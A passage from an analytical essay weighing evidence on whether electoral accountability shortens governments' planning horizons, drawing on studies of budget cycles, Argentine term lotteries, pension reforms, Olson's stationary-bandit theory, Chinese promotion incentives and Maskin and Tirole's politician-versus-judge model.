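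The two studies are compatible if voters like prevention but seldom learn who paid for it. Survey respondents were told exactly what each governor had done, but real governors rarely get that kind of publicity for a levee. Gilens and colleagues cite research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. A legislator who believes this has no reason to advertise the levee, so voters don't hear about it or reward it, and the mistaken belief persists. This could also explain the debris result if residents saw clean streets without knowing that the federal government had paid for the cleanup, but nobody has tested that.

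### Impatience or distrust

Jacobs and Matthews (2008), in *Does Timing Matter?*, tested directly whether delay reduces support for a policy. They gave 1,067 Americans a short brief about a reform to Social Security, the public pension scheme, that would immediately raise taxes and cut benefits a little to avoid a much larger tax rise and benefit cut later. The brief said the crisis was five, ten or forty years away, with the number chosen at random for each respondent.

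Delay reduced support. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for the five-year version was about 0.10 higher than for the forty-year version, roughly the same as the gap between people with and without a college degree. The difference between the ten-year and forty-year versions was half as large and not statistically significant. In some versions, Jacobs and Matthews made the distant benefit larger to compensate for the wait, but this did not increase support.

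Among people who thought the government wastes a lot of tax money, willingness to pay dropped by 18 points out of 100 as the benefit moved from five years away to forty. Delay had no detectable effect among people who thought it wastes less. Impatient voters should discount a late benefit whether or not they trust the government, so this suggests that distrust, rather than impatience, reduced support. However, the pattern was clearest for one of three questions about trust, and among respondents whose brief did not assure them that the plan would work. Testing several measures on several subgroups will sometimes produce a pattern by chance.

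A second wave of interviews strengthened the conclusion. Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, attribute much of the bias towards the present to doubts that a policy will work as planned over decades and that politicians will stick to it. They found little evidence of impatience. Not every later experiment has found that trust makes this difference, but impatience is also a poor predictor of political opinions. *Measuring time preferences in large surveys* describes a cheap way to measure people's patience separately from their attitude to risk. Patient people were more likely to support a local investment with delayed benefits, but patience did not predict support for more complex long-term policies.

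If distrust is the obstacle, changing who controls the money should change public support. *Why citizens don't like paying for public goods* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2015) summarises three experiments on this. In one, Americans considered a petrol tax of a few cents a gallon to repair roads and bridges. Support was a third higher when local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers would run the repairs than when Congress would. Among conservatives, support was twice as high with local governments in charge as with Congress. In the other two, locking the revenue in a dedicated trust fund also raised support, for purposes as different as environmental protection and border control.

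A rule that handed budget decisions to unelected, non-partisan officials did little to reassure respondents. This counts against the argument for insulated rule, which assumes that decision-makers who don't face elections will make better long-term promises. Respondents did trust the Army Corps, whose engineers are unelected, but they also trusted elected local governments. They seem to have cared more about which body would hold the money, and whether it could divert it, than about whether its members faced voters.

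### Spending before elections

Budgets provide evidence of what governments do, rather than what voters say. In a 1975 model by the economist William Nordhaus, a government lowers unemployment before an election, and the resulting inflation comes afterwards. Later researchers looked for the same opportunism in public spending. They use the term "political budget cycle" for spending increases or tax cuts timed for an election.

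Philips (2016), in *Seeing the forest through the trees*, combined 1,198 estimates from 88 studies and found that spending and debt rose around elections, while revenue and the budget balance fell. Because the studies used different units, Philips converted each result into a partial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely elections and budgets move together when other influences are held constant. The correlation was about 0.05 for spending and about −0.11 for the budget balance. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation left unexplained by other factors that elections account for, which is about 0.25 per cent for spending and a little over 1 per cent for the budget balance.

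Mandon and Cazals (2019) are even more sceptical in *Political Budget Cycles*. From 1,037 regressions in 46 studies, they conclude that there is little if any systematic evidence that national leaders manipulate budgets to win re-election. They find much clearer evidence that researchers selectively report such manipulation. Philips also found signs of selective publication, but a small cycle remained after he corrected for it. On either finding, a typical national election does not shift the budget very much.

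Averages can hide larger effects in particular places. Afonso, Alves and Silva Leal (2026), in *Exploring Political Budget Cycles in the EU-27*, used quarterly figures from 2000 to 2024 and found that governments raised spending before regular elections but not before early ones. This is consistent with ministers planning ahead, since they can't prepare for an election nobody has called yet. Heavily indebted countries were more restrained. Asatryan, Christofzik and Nover (2025), in *Doubling down political budget cycles*, found that German town councils and the companies they own together invested over €1 billion more in the year before each round of local elections. About a third of that increase came through the companies and doesn't appear in the councils' own budgets.

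In both studies, investment rises before elections. If elections simply deterred governments from building things, it should fall. Older evidence from richer countries does show a fall. Afonso and colleagues cite research by Katsimi and Sarantides on 19 high-income democracies between 1972 and 1999, where governments moved money from investment to current spending at election time. One explanation for the difference is that voters can see the results of some investments before they vote, but not others. A mayor can open a swimming pool in the third year of a term, but if a railway won't open until year eleven, voters will have seen only roadworks by the next election.

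Part of the pattern may also come from the time it takes to prepare projects. A newly elected government needs a year or two to draw up plans and hire contractors, so its projects would tend to peak late in its term even if ministers never thought about votes. Early elections interrupt that process, which would explain why Afonso and colleagues saw no rise before them. A cycle also shows only that the timing of spending changes. A country could build as much as it should over twenty years and still do most of its building before elections.

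### Legislators who drew their terms by lot

Elections could also shorten politicians' horizons, whatever voters think, because a legislator who may be gone in two years has less reason to start work that will show results only in five. Argentina has twice assigned term lengths by lottery, which gives a better test of this than comparing countries with long and short terms, since those countries differ in many other ways. Dal Bó and Rossi (2011) studied both lotteries in *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians*. When democracy returned in 1983, all 254 members of the lower house took office together, and a draw gave half of them two-year terms and half four-year terms so that later elections could be staggered. In 2001 the whole Senate was renewed, and its members drew terms of two, four or six years.

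J-PAL's *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina*, a summary from a network of economists who run randomised trials, gives results for the first two years, when everyone was still in office. Members with longer terms scored higher on an index of legislative effort, by 0.21 standard deviations in the lower house and 0.46 in the Senate. Deputies with four-year terms attended 57 per cent of committee meetings, against 51 per cent for those with two-year terms, and got nearly twice as many of their bills approved.

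The evidence suggests that campaigning does not explain why members with short terms worked less. Six-year senators worked harder than four-year senators during the first two years, when neither group faced an election. In the lower house, the gap in effort did not widen in the second year, when the two-year deputies were running for re-election. Longer terms also made the most difference to politicians in competitive seats, who could least count on staying in office. Dal Bó and Rossi conclude that members put in more effort when they expected to stay in office long enough to benefit from it.

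Titiunik (2016), in *Drawing Your Senator from a Jar*, studied similar lotteries in the state senates of Arkansas, Illinois and Texas. In the three states combined, senators with two-year terms abstained more often and introduced fewer bills than those with four-year terms, and they did not seem more responsive. So very short terms appear to harm legislators' work.

This is the best causal evidence for premise 2, but it covers a narrow range of term lengths. Every legislator in these experiments still expected an election within six years, so the results favour four years over two but don't show how legislators would behave without elections. Greater effort also doesn't imply foresight, because a hard-working deputy may introduce bills with immediate benefits. And Argentine voters choose between closed party lists, so a deputy who wanted another term had to satisfy the party that drew up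 the list as well as the voters. Some of the insecurity that discouraged work may have come from party leaders.

### When elected governments paid early

Pensions are a good test of whether elected governments can invest for the long term, because saving for future pensions means collecting more money from workers decades before paying it out. In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), Jacobs traced pension policy in Britain, Germany, Canada and the United States from the founding of each scheme to its later reforms. He argues that a government willing to invest must survive the next election, be confident that the investment will pay off, and get the plan past organised groups, which would usually rather shift costs onto somebody else now than share a sacrifice for later gains.

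Canada overcame all three in 1997. Two years earlier, its chief actuary had warned that the Canada Pension Plan's fund would run out by 2015, which gave ministers a credible forecast of the cost of inaction. The federal government and most of the provinces agreed to raise contributions from under 6 per cent of covered earnings to 9.9 per cent by 2003. Without the increase, the rate would eventually have had to exceed 14 per cent. A new board, at arm's length from ministers, invests the surplus in shares, bonds and other assets. The governing Liberals ran less risk than the size of the increase suggests, because the provinces shared responsibility for the decision and the conservative opposition was split between two parties. The Liberals won the next election, in 2000.

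The United States reformed Social Security in 1983, when the scheme was months away from being unable to pay full benefits. A bipartisan commission under Alan Greenspan made recommendations, and leaders of both parties backed the final package, so neither party could easily campaign against it. Congress brought forward payroll tax increases and built up a large surplus. It also gradually raised the normal retirement age from 65 to 67, a change that takes until 2027 to complete.

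That delay was politically useful, because voters pay little attention to the distant future and reform is easier when the pain comes late. Jacobs and Matthews cite the political scientist Paul Pierson's finding that Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher both scheduled the deepest cuts to earnings-related pensions for more than a decade after the law passed. But the government that voted for a higher retirement age in 2027 asked almost nothing of people at the time, so the change is not a long-term bet in the sense used here. The payroll tax did impose a burden at the time, but what became of the surplus is still in dispute. The fund lent it to the Treasury, and critics have long called the fund an accounting fiction because later governments could spend what they borrowed. Canadian contributors have firmer grounds for believing that the money is still there.

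These cases disprove the strong version of premise 2, that elected governments cannot impose costs now for benefits decades away. They also suggest why such reforms are not more common. Pension schemes employ actuaries who publish long-range forecasts, and the workers who pay more today expect to draw the pensions themselves. Climate policy also has long-range forecasts, but much of the benefit goes to strangers. In both countries, the parties or levels of government also shared the blame, so voters had less chance than usual to punish anyone. A defender of insulated rule could fairly say that the reforms succeeded because politicians had arranged some insulation from voters. But that insulation covered only one decision, and voters could still remove them over everything else.

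Lee Kuan Yew said landlords had blocked land reforms in the Philippines and Pakistan. The peasants who stood to gain were not impatient, and they had plenty of reasons to want land. An unelected ruler who relied on the landlords' support would have faced the same opposition, so the example counts mainly against elections that a small group can control.

### Giving the future a voice

Several democracies have tried to make their governments plan further ahead by appointing someone to speak for people who cannot vote yet. Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and appointed a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, to lead it. He could demand information from ministries and give opinions on bills, and he could slow a bill down by asking for time to prepare his opinion. Some Knesset members resented the interference. When his term ended in 2006, the Knesset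 appointed no successor, and it later abolished the post.

Hungary's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2007 and chose Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, for the post the following year. He could investigate citizens' complaints and challenge projects that threatened the environment. The office lasted in that form for less than four years, until a new constitution took effect in 2012 and merged the country's separate ombudsmen into one. The commissioner for future generations became a deputy ombudsman with weaker powers.

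Wales gave its commissioner less power, and the office has lasted longer. The Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. The commissioner can review what these bodies do and make recommendations, but cannot veto anything. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway around Newport that would have cost well over £1 billion. In 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it, although a planning inspector had recommended building it. Drakeford cited the cost and the environmental damage, so it is hard to say how much Howe's opposition contributed.

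The road's supporters had also appealed to the future, because they expected the road to relieve congestion for decades. A commissioner can insist that ministers think about people in 2050, but ministers and voters still have to decide whether those people would be better off with the motorway or the wetlands. The three offices also shared a problem with Jacobs and Matthews's distrustful voters, since any promise to the future depends on what the next parliament does. Governments had reason to abolish offices strong enough to obstruct them, and a weak office survives partly because ministers can ignore it.

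Another approach is the citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lot to resemble the population. They hear evidence and debate for several weekends before making recommendations. This deals with the problem of invisible results, since members have time to learn what a policy would do, and none of them has to run for re-election. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens considered climate change, and 80 per cent said they would pay higher taxes on carbon-intensive activities. The Irish parliament later wrote into law a carbon tax that rises each year to €100 a tonne in 2030.

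France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, which brought together 150 people in 2019 and 2020, had less success. It made 149 proposals. President Macron, who had promised to pass them on unfiltered, immediately rejected three, and the law that followed in 2021 weakened many of the others. The convention avoided proposing a carbon tax, which had set off the yellow-vest protests in 2018. Its members took a long view and were well informed, but the decisions were left to politicians who still had to face voters who had not taken part in the convention.

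## Whether unelected rulers look further ahead

Premise 3 is that rulers look further ahead when voters cannot remove them. Such rulers can still lose power through coups, party rivals, revolts or old age, so the premise depends on how secure they are. It also depends on whether secure rulers gain from their country's prosperity. The economist Mancur Olson gave the best-known argument that they do.

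### Roving and stationary bandits

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) starts with a villager in southern Italy who thought monarchy was the best government because the king owns the country and, like any homeowner, fixes faulty wiring. Olson found some support for this view in 1920s China, where warlords ruled much of the country. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his territory heavily but used his army to suppress bandits, and most people there apparently preferred him to the bandits.

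Olson explains this by comparing two kinds of thief. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because another gang will take whatever he leaves. Villagers plant very little when they expect to lose the whole crop, and soon there is hardly anything to steal. A stationary bandit settles in one place, keeps other thieves out and takes part of each harvest as a tax. Because people keep the rest, they have a reason to plant, and over the years he collects more than he could by plunder. He also gains from keeping the peace and building roads, since he taxes the extra income they produce. Olson calls this stake in a whole society's income an "encompassing interest".

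The argument assumes a greedy, calculating ruler. This makes it a useful defence of insulated rule, because it doesn't rely on his kindness, but it also implies that he will tax his subjects as heavily as he profitably can.

### How much a greedy ruler would invest

McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, turned the idea into a mathematical model. Azfar and McGuire (2001), in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, restate it compactly. Let *Y* be national income, *G* spending on public goods and *T* the tax rate. The ruler chooses *T* and *G* to maximise what he has left after paying for the public goods:

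*T·Y* − *G*

At his best choice, two conditions hold:

- *Y*<sub>G</sub> = 1/*T*
- *Y*<sub>T</sub> = −*Y*/*T*

*Y*<sub>G</sub> is the increase in national income from one more pound of public goods. The first condition means he keeps spending until the last pound spent brings in one pound of tax. *Y*<sub>T</sub> is the change in national income as the tax rate rises. The second condition means he raises the rate until any further increase would lose as much revenue by discouraging work as it would gain.

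A ruler who takes a third of national income in tax profits from an investment only if it adds more than three times its cost to that income. Suppose a railway costs £100 million and adds £250 million to national income. The country would gain £150 million, but the ruler would collect only about £83 million in tax, so he won't build it.

A governing majority has a larger stake than an autocrat, because its members earn wages and profits as well as controlling taxes. Suppose they earn a third of national income in the market. At the autocrat's preferred tax rate, the last pound of tax shrinks national income by three pounds, one of which comes out of their own earnings, so they gain by lowering the rate. McGuire and Olson prove that a majority with a large enough share of market income would redistribute nothing to itself and provide the ideal amount of public goods. Real democracies often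 fall short of this. Olson points out that a lobby representing 1 per cent of the economy has reason to keep pursuing favours until the cost to society reaches a hundred times the lobby's gain.

Rulers may also want things other than revenue. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson treats the stationary bandit as a profit-maximiser, and offers Stalin and Mao as counter-examples. Olson did recognise that autocrats' pursuit of military power and prestige costs their subjects far more than palaces do. A ruler who wants these things may look decades ahead but use that time to prepare for war.

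### The chance of still being in power

These equations leave out time. McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, says that his later version has no explicit time dimension and that the king keeps power indefinitely at no cost. Olson dealt with time separately. If a farm worth 100 earns 10 a year and the ruler taxes those earnings at a third, he needs thirty years of taxes to collect what the farm is worth. If he expects to rule for less than that, he gains by seizing it, unless the seizure frightens other owners out of investing. Even a king has the incentives of a roving bandit if he cares only about the next twelve months.

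How far ahead a ruler has reason to plan depends on his chance of staying in office. The chances in this table are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any other values.

| Who holds power | Assumed chance of keeping it | Chance of holding it continuously for 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| An autocrat | 90% each year | 0.9²⁰ = 12% |
| An elected leader | 60% at each four-yearly election | 0.6⁵ = 8% |
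| A ruling party that faces no free elections | 98% each year | 0.98²⁰ = 67% |

An autocrat with a 90 per cent chance of keeping power each year is about as unlikely as the elected leader to be in office when the benefits of a twenty-year project arrive. Suppose a railway costs 100 million today and, from the eleventh year on, adds 60 million a year to national income, of which the government takes 20 million. Ignoring interest and wear, and weighting each year's 20 million by the chance that the autocrat is still there to collect it, his expected revenue is about 63 million. That is less than the railway's cost, so he refuses to build it. He would accept a road with the same cost and yearly benefit that opened next year, because his expected revenue would be 180 million. The ruling party expects about 800 million from the railway and builds it.

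Elected parties also outlast their leaders. If two parties are evenly matched, each may lose several elections over twenty years and still have about a one-in-two chance of being in office at the end. A deposed autocrat is more likely to be in exile, in prison or dead than back in office. An elected party therefore has some reason to care about the state of the country in twenty years, although it may hesitate to pay for a railway that its rivals could open.

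An autocrat's hold on power usually becomes more secure with time. Clague, Keefer and colleagues (1996), in *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies*, calculated from records for 1948 to 1982 that an autocrat faced a 32 per cent risk of a coup attempt in his first year and 20 per cent in his second. In most years after the sixth, the risk was below 10 per cent. They suggest that officers obey a ruler mainly because they expect other officers to do so, and that this expectation strengthens each year he survives. But a ruler whose risk of losing power stays at 5 per cent a year has only a 36 per cent chance of lasting another twenty years.

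A durable party, rather than a strongman, is therefore the strongest case for premise 3. Clague and colleagues cite Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party, whose presidents served a single six-year term while the party's leadership planned much further ahead. A well-organised party can also restrain its own leader. In Gehlbach and Keefer's *Investment Without Democracy* (2007), party members invest because they can act together if the autocrat tries to seize their property. But a party loses some of this advantage if it lets one man dominate it. China's legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, which made the next succession harder to predict.

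### Tenure, heirs and old age

If rulers who feel secure in power plan further ahead, long-serving autocrats should treat property better than new ones. Clague and colleagues tested this with several measures of how safe property and contracts were. One was the share of a country's money that people keep in banks instead of in cash, which falls when people fear that a bank or the government will take their deposits. They found that property and contract rights were more secure the longer an autocrat had ruled and, among democracies, the longer the democracy had lasted.

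Good policies might keep a ruler in office, which would produce the same pattern. Clague and colleagues argue that the bias probably runs the other way, because insecure autocrats often seize property to pay soldiers and allies, and some stay in power by doing so. But others have found that property is less secure under longer-lasting regimes, so the pattern may depend on which countries and measures researchers choose.

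The result for democracies shows that private investors can plan far ahead even when politicians don't. Olson notes that people in secure democracies set up trusts for their great-grandchildren, although their leaders may have shorter terms than many dictators. Investors rely on courts to enforce contracts whoever wins the next election. This helps private projects such as factories, but it doesn't give a cabinet any reason to fund long-term public ones such as railways.

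A ruler who wants his child to succeed him may care about the country beyond his own lifetime, and Olson thought this made the cry "long live the king" unusually sincere. *The Logic of Hereditary Rule* (Besley and Reynal-Querol, 2017) tests the idea on leaders of 197 countries between 1874 and 2004. It classes leaders as hereditary if a parent or grandparent had also led the country, which was true of 6.4 per cent. Hereditary leaders stayed in office for 11.5 years on average, against 5 for the rest. Growth was higher under hereditary leaders where courts or legislatures did little to constrain them, but heredity made no difference where constraints were strong. In the raw figures, countries with neither a hereditary leader nor strong constraints grew by 0.89 per cent a year, compared with an average of about 2 per cent for every other combination.

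Hereditary rulers did better than other unconstrained rulers, but only about as well as constrained leaders without famous parents. Besley and Reynal-Querol attribute this to something close to accountability. In their model, a group such as army officers or nobles decides whether the ruler's child may inherit, and the ruler governs well to earn its approval. They found that poor growth made a hereditary line more likely to end. A king whose child's succession no group could block would still have a long horizon, but not this pressure to govern well.

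*Property rights in dictatorships* reports a similar advantage for monarchies, which it finds protect property relatively well even compared with democracies. The paper's explanation is that a settled succession reassures the ruler's allies as well as his family, so they have less reason to grab what they can.

Most autocrats have no settled heir, so their horizons may shorten as they age. Jong-A-Pin and Mierau (2022), cited by Millemaci and colleagues, found that growth deteriorates as autocratic leaders get older. Shorter horizons could explain this, but so could illness or a tired circle of advisers. Clague and colleagues doubted that old age matters much, because even an 80-year-old American man could expect to live more than five more years. That may be long enough for a ruler to care about his credit with lenders, but it is too short for him to see a ten-year railway finished.

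### When prosperity threatens the ruler

In Olson's theory, a secure ruler with a large stake in the economy should invest the most. The political scientist James Robinson thinks the opposite can happen, because development may help people organise against the ruler. According to Millemaci and colleagues, Robinson wrote in 1998 that the institutions development needs, such as property rights and the rule of law, are "essentially antagonistic" to keeping a dictator in power. A court that can stop the ruler from taking a factory may also stop him from jailing its owner for funding an opponent.

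Robinson (2001), in *When is a State Predatory?*, builds this danger into a model. Olson's investment condition can also be written as *T·Y*<sub>G</sub> = 1, meaning that the ruler's gain from the last pound equals its cost. In the same notation, Robinson's condition is:

*T·Y*<sub>G</sub> = 1 + *δ·p′*(*G*)·(*V*<sub>in</sub> − *V*<sub>out</sub>)

Here *p′*(*G*) is the rise in the ruler's chance of losing power from one more pound of public goods, *V*<sub>in</sub> − *V*<sub>out</sub> is how much better off he is in power than out of it, and *δ*, between 0 and 1, is the weight he gives to the future. The extra term is a political cost that grows with his patience.

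Suppose a railway costs 100 million and quickly brings the ruler 133 million in tax, but raises the risk of a successful revolt by 5 percentage points. Staying in power is worth 1,000 million more to him than losing it. A fully patient ruler counts the added risk as a cost of 50 million, so the total cost of 150 million exceeds the tax and he refuses to build. A ruler who gives the future half as much weight counts the risk as only 25 million, so the total is 125 million and he builds. Patience makes policy worse in this example, but if the railway's benefits also came late, patience would raise their value to the ruler too. Robinson treats the question of which effect is larger as one for evidence to settle.

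Much of Robinson's evidence concerns roads and railways. Zaire had about 90,000 miles of road at independence, but only 6,000 were left by the late 1970s under Mobutu Sese Seko, who thought better infrastructure would help citizens organise against him. Rafael Trujillo came to control about 85 per cent of the Dominican economy, yet avoided building roads to villages. In 1850, Russia had 501 km of railway and Austria-Hungary 1,357 km, while Britain had 9,797 km. Poorer countries would have built less anyway, but Robinson cites historians who found that officials in both empires feared trains would carry revolutionaries.

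Robinson also argues that the successful autocrats of East Asia don't fit Olson's theory. He finds no evidence that Park Chung Hee in South Korea, Chiang Kai-shek in Taiwan or Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore owned anything like Trujillo's share of the economy, or that they hoped to found dynasties. The claim about dynasties is weaker, since Chiang's son became president in 1978 and Lee's son became prime minister in 2004. Robinson's explanation is that these countries had educated workers, who make public investment more productive, and few natural resources for a ruler to live on. South Korea and Taiwan also faced a communist threat, and responded with land reform that gave the rural poor a stake in the existing order.

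Robinson's objection also affects the evidence on tenure. In *Economic theories of dictatorship*, Debs (2010) criticises Olson for treating a ruler's time in office as independent of his policies, when some dictators may survive because their economies grow slowly and no rival can build a following. Debs also describes work by Besley and Kudamatsu, who found that autocracies grew faster where the clique around the leader could replace him without losing its own position. This fits the finding about hereditary rulers, since in both cases the better-performing autocrat has to satisfy someone other than voters.

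### Officials who answer to their superiors

A ruler who plans for twenty years still needs officials to carry out the plan, and their horizons may be much shorter than his. Debs describes how rulers in Mughal India, the Ottoman Empire and Mobutu's Zaire gave officials short and uncertain postings so that none could build a local following. This protected the rulers, but officials had no reason to improve a province they would soon leave, so they plundered it instead.

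China's Communist Party relies more on the hope of promotion. In a promotion contest, superiors compare officials of the same rank and advance those with the best results. Yang (2024), in *China: Autocracy 2.0*, argues that the party deliberately keeps promotions scarce so that officials compete for them and tie their own ambitions to the regime's success. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou (2005) found that provincial leaders were more likely to be promoted if their provinces' economies grew faster. Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu (2012) found that officials with ties to top leaders ranked substantially higher in the party's Central Committee, but found no such advantage for those who delivered growth. Officials may therefore need to please particular patrons as well as produce results.

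An official has to show results before the next promotion decision. For example, a mayor who expects to move on in four years might have the budget for either an exhibition hall worth 10 million to residents or storm drains worth 30 million. If visiting superiors notice 90 per cent of the hall's value but only 20 per cent of the drains', the mayor will build the hall, because it earns credit for 9 million and the drains would earn credit for only 6 million.

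The political scientist Ning Leng, who studies how Chinese officials use companies for political purposes, calls such schemes "visibility projects". *China's Edifice Complex*, published in Foreign Affairs in 2026, argues that they have spread to virtually every sector the state has tried to develop. Its examples include underused airports, empty exhibition centres and technology zones unrelated to local industry's needs. The essay argues that officials build them to impress superiors, taking money from plainer projects that would do more for growth. Yang sees a similar bias in national spending, with money going to projects that display the country's strength while health care for rural children is underfunded.

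Hui Zhou (2020), in *When China's Long Game Short Circuits*, describes how the same incentives can distort a sensible goal. Small pig farms were polluting soil and water, and once cleaner farming became a political priority, local officials wanted to show quick results. Some counties announced they would become "zero-pig counties" instead of helping farmers change their methods. The closures and an outbreak of swine fever cut the supply of pork so far that its price doubled in a year. The agriculture ministry then introduced measures to support pig farming.

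These officials behave much like the American politicians who won votes for disaster relief but not for flood defences. Their superiors ought to be better judges than voters, since a ministry can send engineers to inspect the drains, but they still depend partly on local officials, who have reason to hide bad news. Residents whose streets flood every summer know that the drains are bad, but they can't vote the mayor out.

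### The reply from Beijing

*China's long-termism is built on constant reform, not fixed blueprint*, published on 15 June 2026 in the Communist Party-owned newspaper Global Times, responds to the Foreign Affairs essay. It accepts that visibility projects occur but treats them as minor flaws in a sound system. It describes long-term planning as keeping a goal for decades while revising the methods. In its account, local governments try out policies and bear the consequences of failures before the central government adopts what works. The article also lists changes in the five-year plan that began in 2026: performance reviews no longer follow officials' short terms, auditors track large projects from the first day, and investigators can pursue officials for life over hidden local debts.

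The reply is right that waste in many cities does not rule out persistence by the central government. China has expanded its high-speed railways and its electric-vehicle industry through several changes of leadership, which is hard to explain if everyone in government looks only four years ahead. This shows that the party can stick to a goal, though not that the investments were worth their cost.

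The reforms, though, support the critics' view of officials' incentives, since reviews would not need to be separated from short terms if short terms had not been distorting decisions. The rule on debt is also not entirely new. Xi Jinping announced lifetime accountability for local borrowing in 2017, and the finance ministry still counted 14.3 trillion yuan of hidden local debt at the end of 2023. Some of that debt was older than the rule, so the figure doesn't prove that the rule failed, but it gives little reason to assume that announcing a rule will change what officials do.

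The new audits are also too recent to have shown results. If they work, more of the airports and technology zones approved under the current plan should attract the traffic and tenants their planners forecast. The audits could also make officials timid. A mayor who may be investigated over a bad loan at any time in their life has a reason to avoid borrowing for showy projects, but also for a sound railway that will lose money for its first fifteen years.

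## When officials who do not face voters decide better

Democracies also give some decisions to people whom voters cannot remove, such as judges, central bankers and regulators. The effect of insulation from voters is easier to see in these officials than in autocrats, because the officials work in countries that still have elections, a free press and a parliament.

### The politician and the judge

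*The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) uses a simple mathematical model to ask which decisions should go to such officials. A government has to choose between two actions in each of two periods, for example whether to build a railway this term and whether to reform pensions the next. One action is right for the public and the other is wrong. Voters don't know which is which, but they think one of them more likely to be right, and this is the popular action. An official does know. Three quantities determine who should decide:

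- *p* is the chance that the popular action is right. It is at least one half. Technical questions lower it, and questions on which voters have long experience raise it.
- *π* (here just a label) is the chance that the official wants what voters would want if they knew the facts. An official who doesn't share their interests wants the opposite, perhaps as a favour to some interest group.
- *δ* is the strength of the wish to keep office: the value to the official of staying for the second period, divided by the value of getting her own way in the first. The wish is strong if *δ* is above 1.

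Maskin and Tirole measure welfare as the expected number of right decisions, from 0 to 2. The last column is for a fairly technical question (*p* = 0.55) and a fairly trustworthy pool of officials (*π* = 0.7).

| Who decides | Welfare over two periods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Voters, by referendum | 2*p* | 1.10 |
| An official who never faces voters | 2*π* | 1.40 |
| An elected official with a strong wish for office | *p* + *π* | 1.25 |
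| An elected official with a weak wish for office | *π*[1 + *π* + 2*p*(1 − *π*)] | 1.42 |

The unaccountable official, whom Maskin and Tirole call a judge, does what she wants in both periods and is right 70 per cent of the time. An elected official who badly wants to stay in office panders in the first period, choosing the popular action whatever she knows, and is right only 55 per cent of the time then. Since every such politician does the same, voters learn nothing about her and keep her. In the second period she has no more elections to win, so she does what she wants. Her total is always halfway between the referendum's and the judge's, so one of those two does better than she does whenever *p* and *π* differ.

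A politician who cares less about staying does what she wants in both periods, just as the judge does, but voters can learn from her first choice how likely she is to share their interests. There is a 38.5 per cent chance that she shares them and the popular action is right, and a 13.5 per cent chance that she doesn't and it is wrong, so she picks the popular action 52 per cent of the time. A politician who picked it therefore has a 74 per cent chance (0.385/0.52) of sharing voters' interests, and one who didn't has a 66 per cent chance. A newcomer has a 70 per cent chance, so voters re-elect a politician who picked the popular action and replace one who didn't. That raises the chance of a right decision in the second period from 70 per cent to about 72 per cent.

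Elections help by removing bad officials and harm by tempting good ones to pander. When officials strongly want office, the benefit disappears but the harm remains, so the elected official goes from slightly better than the judge to clearly worse. The benefit is small in this example because voters who barely know which action is right can't infer much from the official's choice. If *p* were 0.8, the public would be right more often than the official, and the ranking would change again, with a referendum scoring 1.60, the pandering politician 1.50 and the judge 1.40.

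The judge in Maskin and Tirole's model does better only because she knows more, probably means well and can act on what she knows. She is no more patient than a politician, so the model doesn't support insulating officials on the ground that they take a longer view. An argument for insulation based on this model needs evidence that *π*, the chance that an official shares the public's interests, is higher than *p*, the chance that the popular choice is right.

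The case for unelected officials can be weaker for large decisions, because a politician may care enough about her legacy to risk losing office. Suppose that getting her way on an ordinary matter is worth 1 to her, that holding office is worth another 1, and that she counts the next period at 0.9 of its value. Her *δ* is then 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and she panders. If this period's decision is worth 3 to her because she wants to be remembered for it, *δ* falls to 1.8 ÷ 3 = 0.6 and she follows her own judgement. For this reason Maskin and Tirole prefer politicians to judges for decisions such as whether to go to war, although a referendum may be better still. A prime minister might likewise accept the electoral risk of building a national railway for the sake of a legacy, though less readily if a successor will open it.

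### Why late evidence favours the judge

So far, voters have had to choose before learning whether the first decision was right. Let *q* be the chance that they find out before the election. If *δq* is above 1, even an official with bad aims takes the right action in the first period, because voters will probably catch her otherwise. Welfare rises to 1 + *π*, or 1.70 in the example, which is higher than in any row of the table. Maskin and Tirole call this "forward-looking pandering", since the official tries to please voters who will know more on election day than they do now.

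If a politician values staying in office twice as much as getting her way (*δ* = 2), voters need a better than even chance of learning the truth for the best result. With a lower chance, bad officials may still behave well some of the time, and elections would still do better than the judge. But once the chance falls below a quarter, politicians may return to pandering all the time, which gives welfare of 1.25. The best result also depends partly on the model having only two periods. When Maskin and Tirole consider a continuing line of officials, the bad ones behave well only some of the time.

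When a city changes its bus timetable, it is clear within months whether people are waiting longer, but for a railway that opens in its eleventh year, *q* is close to zero at the first two elections. This gives premise 2 a firmer basis than voter myopia does, because even perfectly patient voters would have to judge the government without knowing whether it had chosen well.

But governments can raise *q*. Maskin and Tirole suggest that this is the purpose of independent evaluators such as the US General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office, which examines how the federal government spends money. They tentatively add that evaluators should not be elected, because elected evaluators might also tell voters what they want to hear. Canada's chief actuary did this kind of work when he warned that the pension fund would run out. In the third year of a railway project, an auditor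 can report whether the tunnels are on budget, though not whether passengers will come. Unelected experts can therefore make elections work better while politicians still make the decisions.

### Technical questions

In an extension of the model, an official learns which action is right only through her own effort. Suppose getting her way is worth 1 to her, the effort lowers her payoff by 0.2, and *p* is still 0.55. The judge does the research, because without it she would follow the popular view and be wrong 45 per cent of the time. A well-meaning politician gains less from research, because she loses her job if she finds that the unpopular action is right and takes it. If she values the next period 0.9 times as much as the present one, she does the research only when *δ* is below about 0.74. She would still willingly pay for an opinion poll. Maskin and Tirole conclude that technical decisions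 may be best left to judges or appointed officials, but they admit that treating polls as pure waste probably exaggerates the case against politicians.

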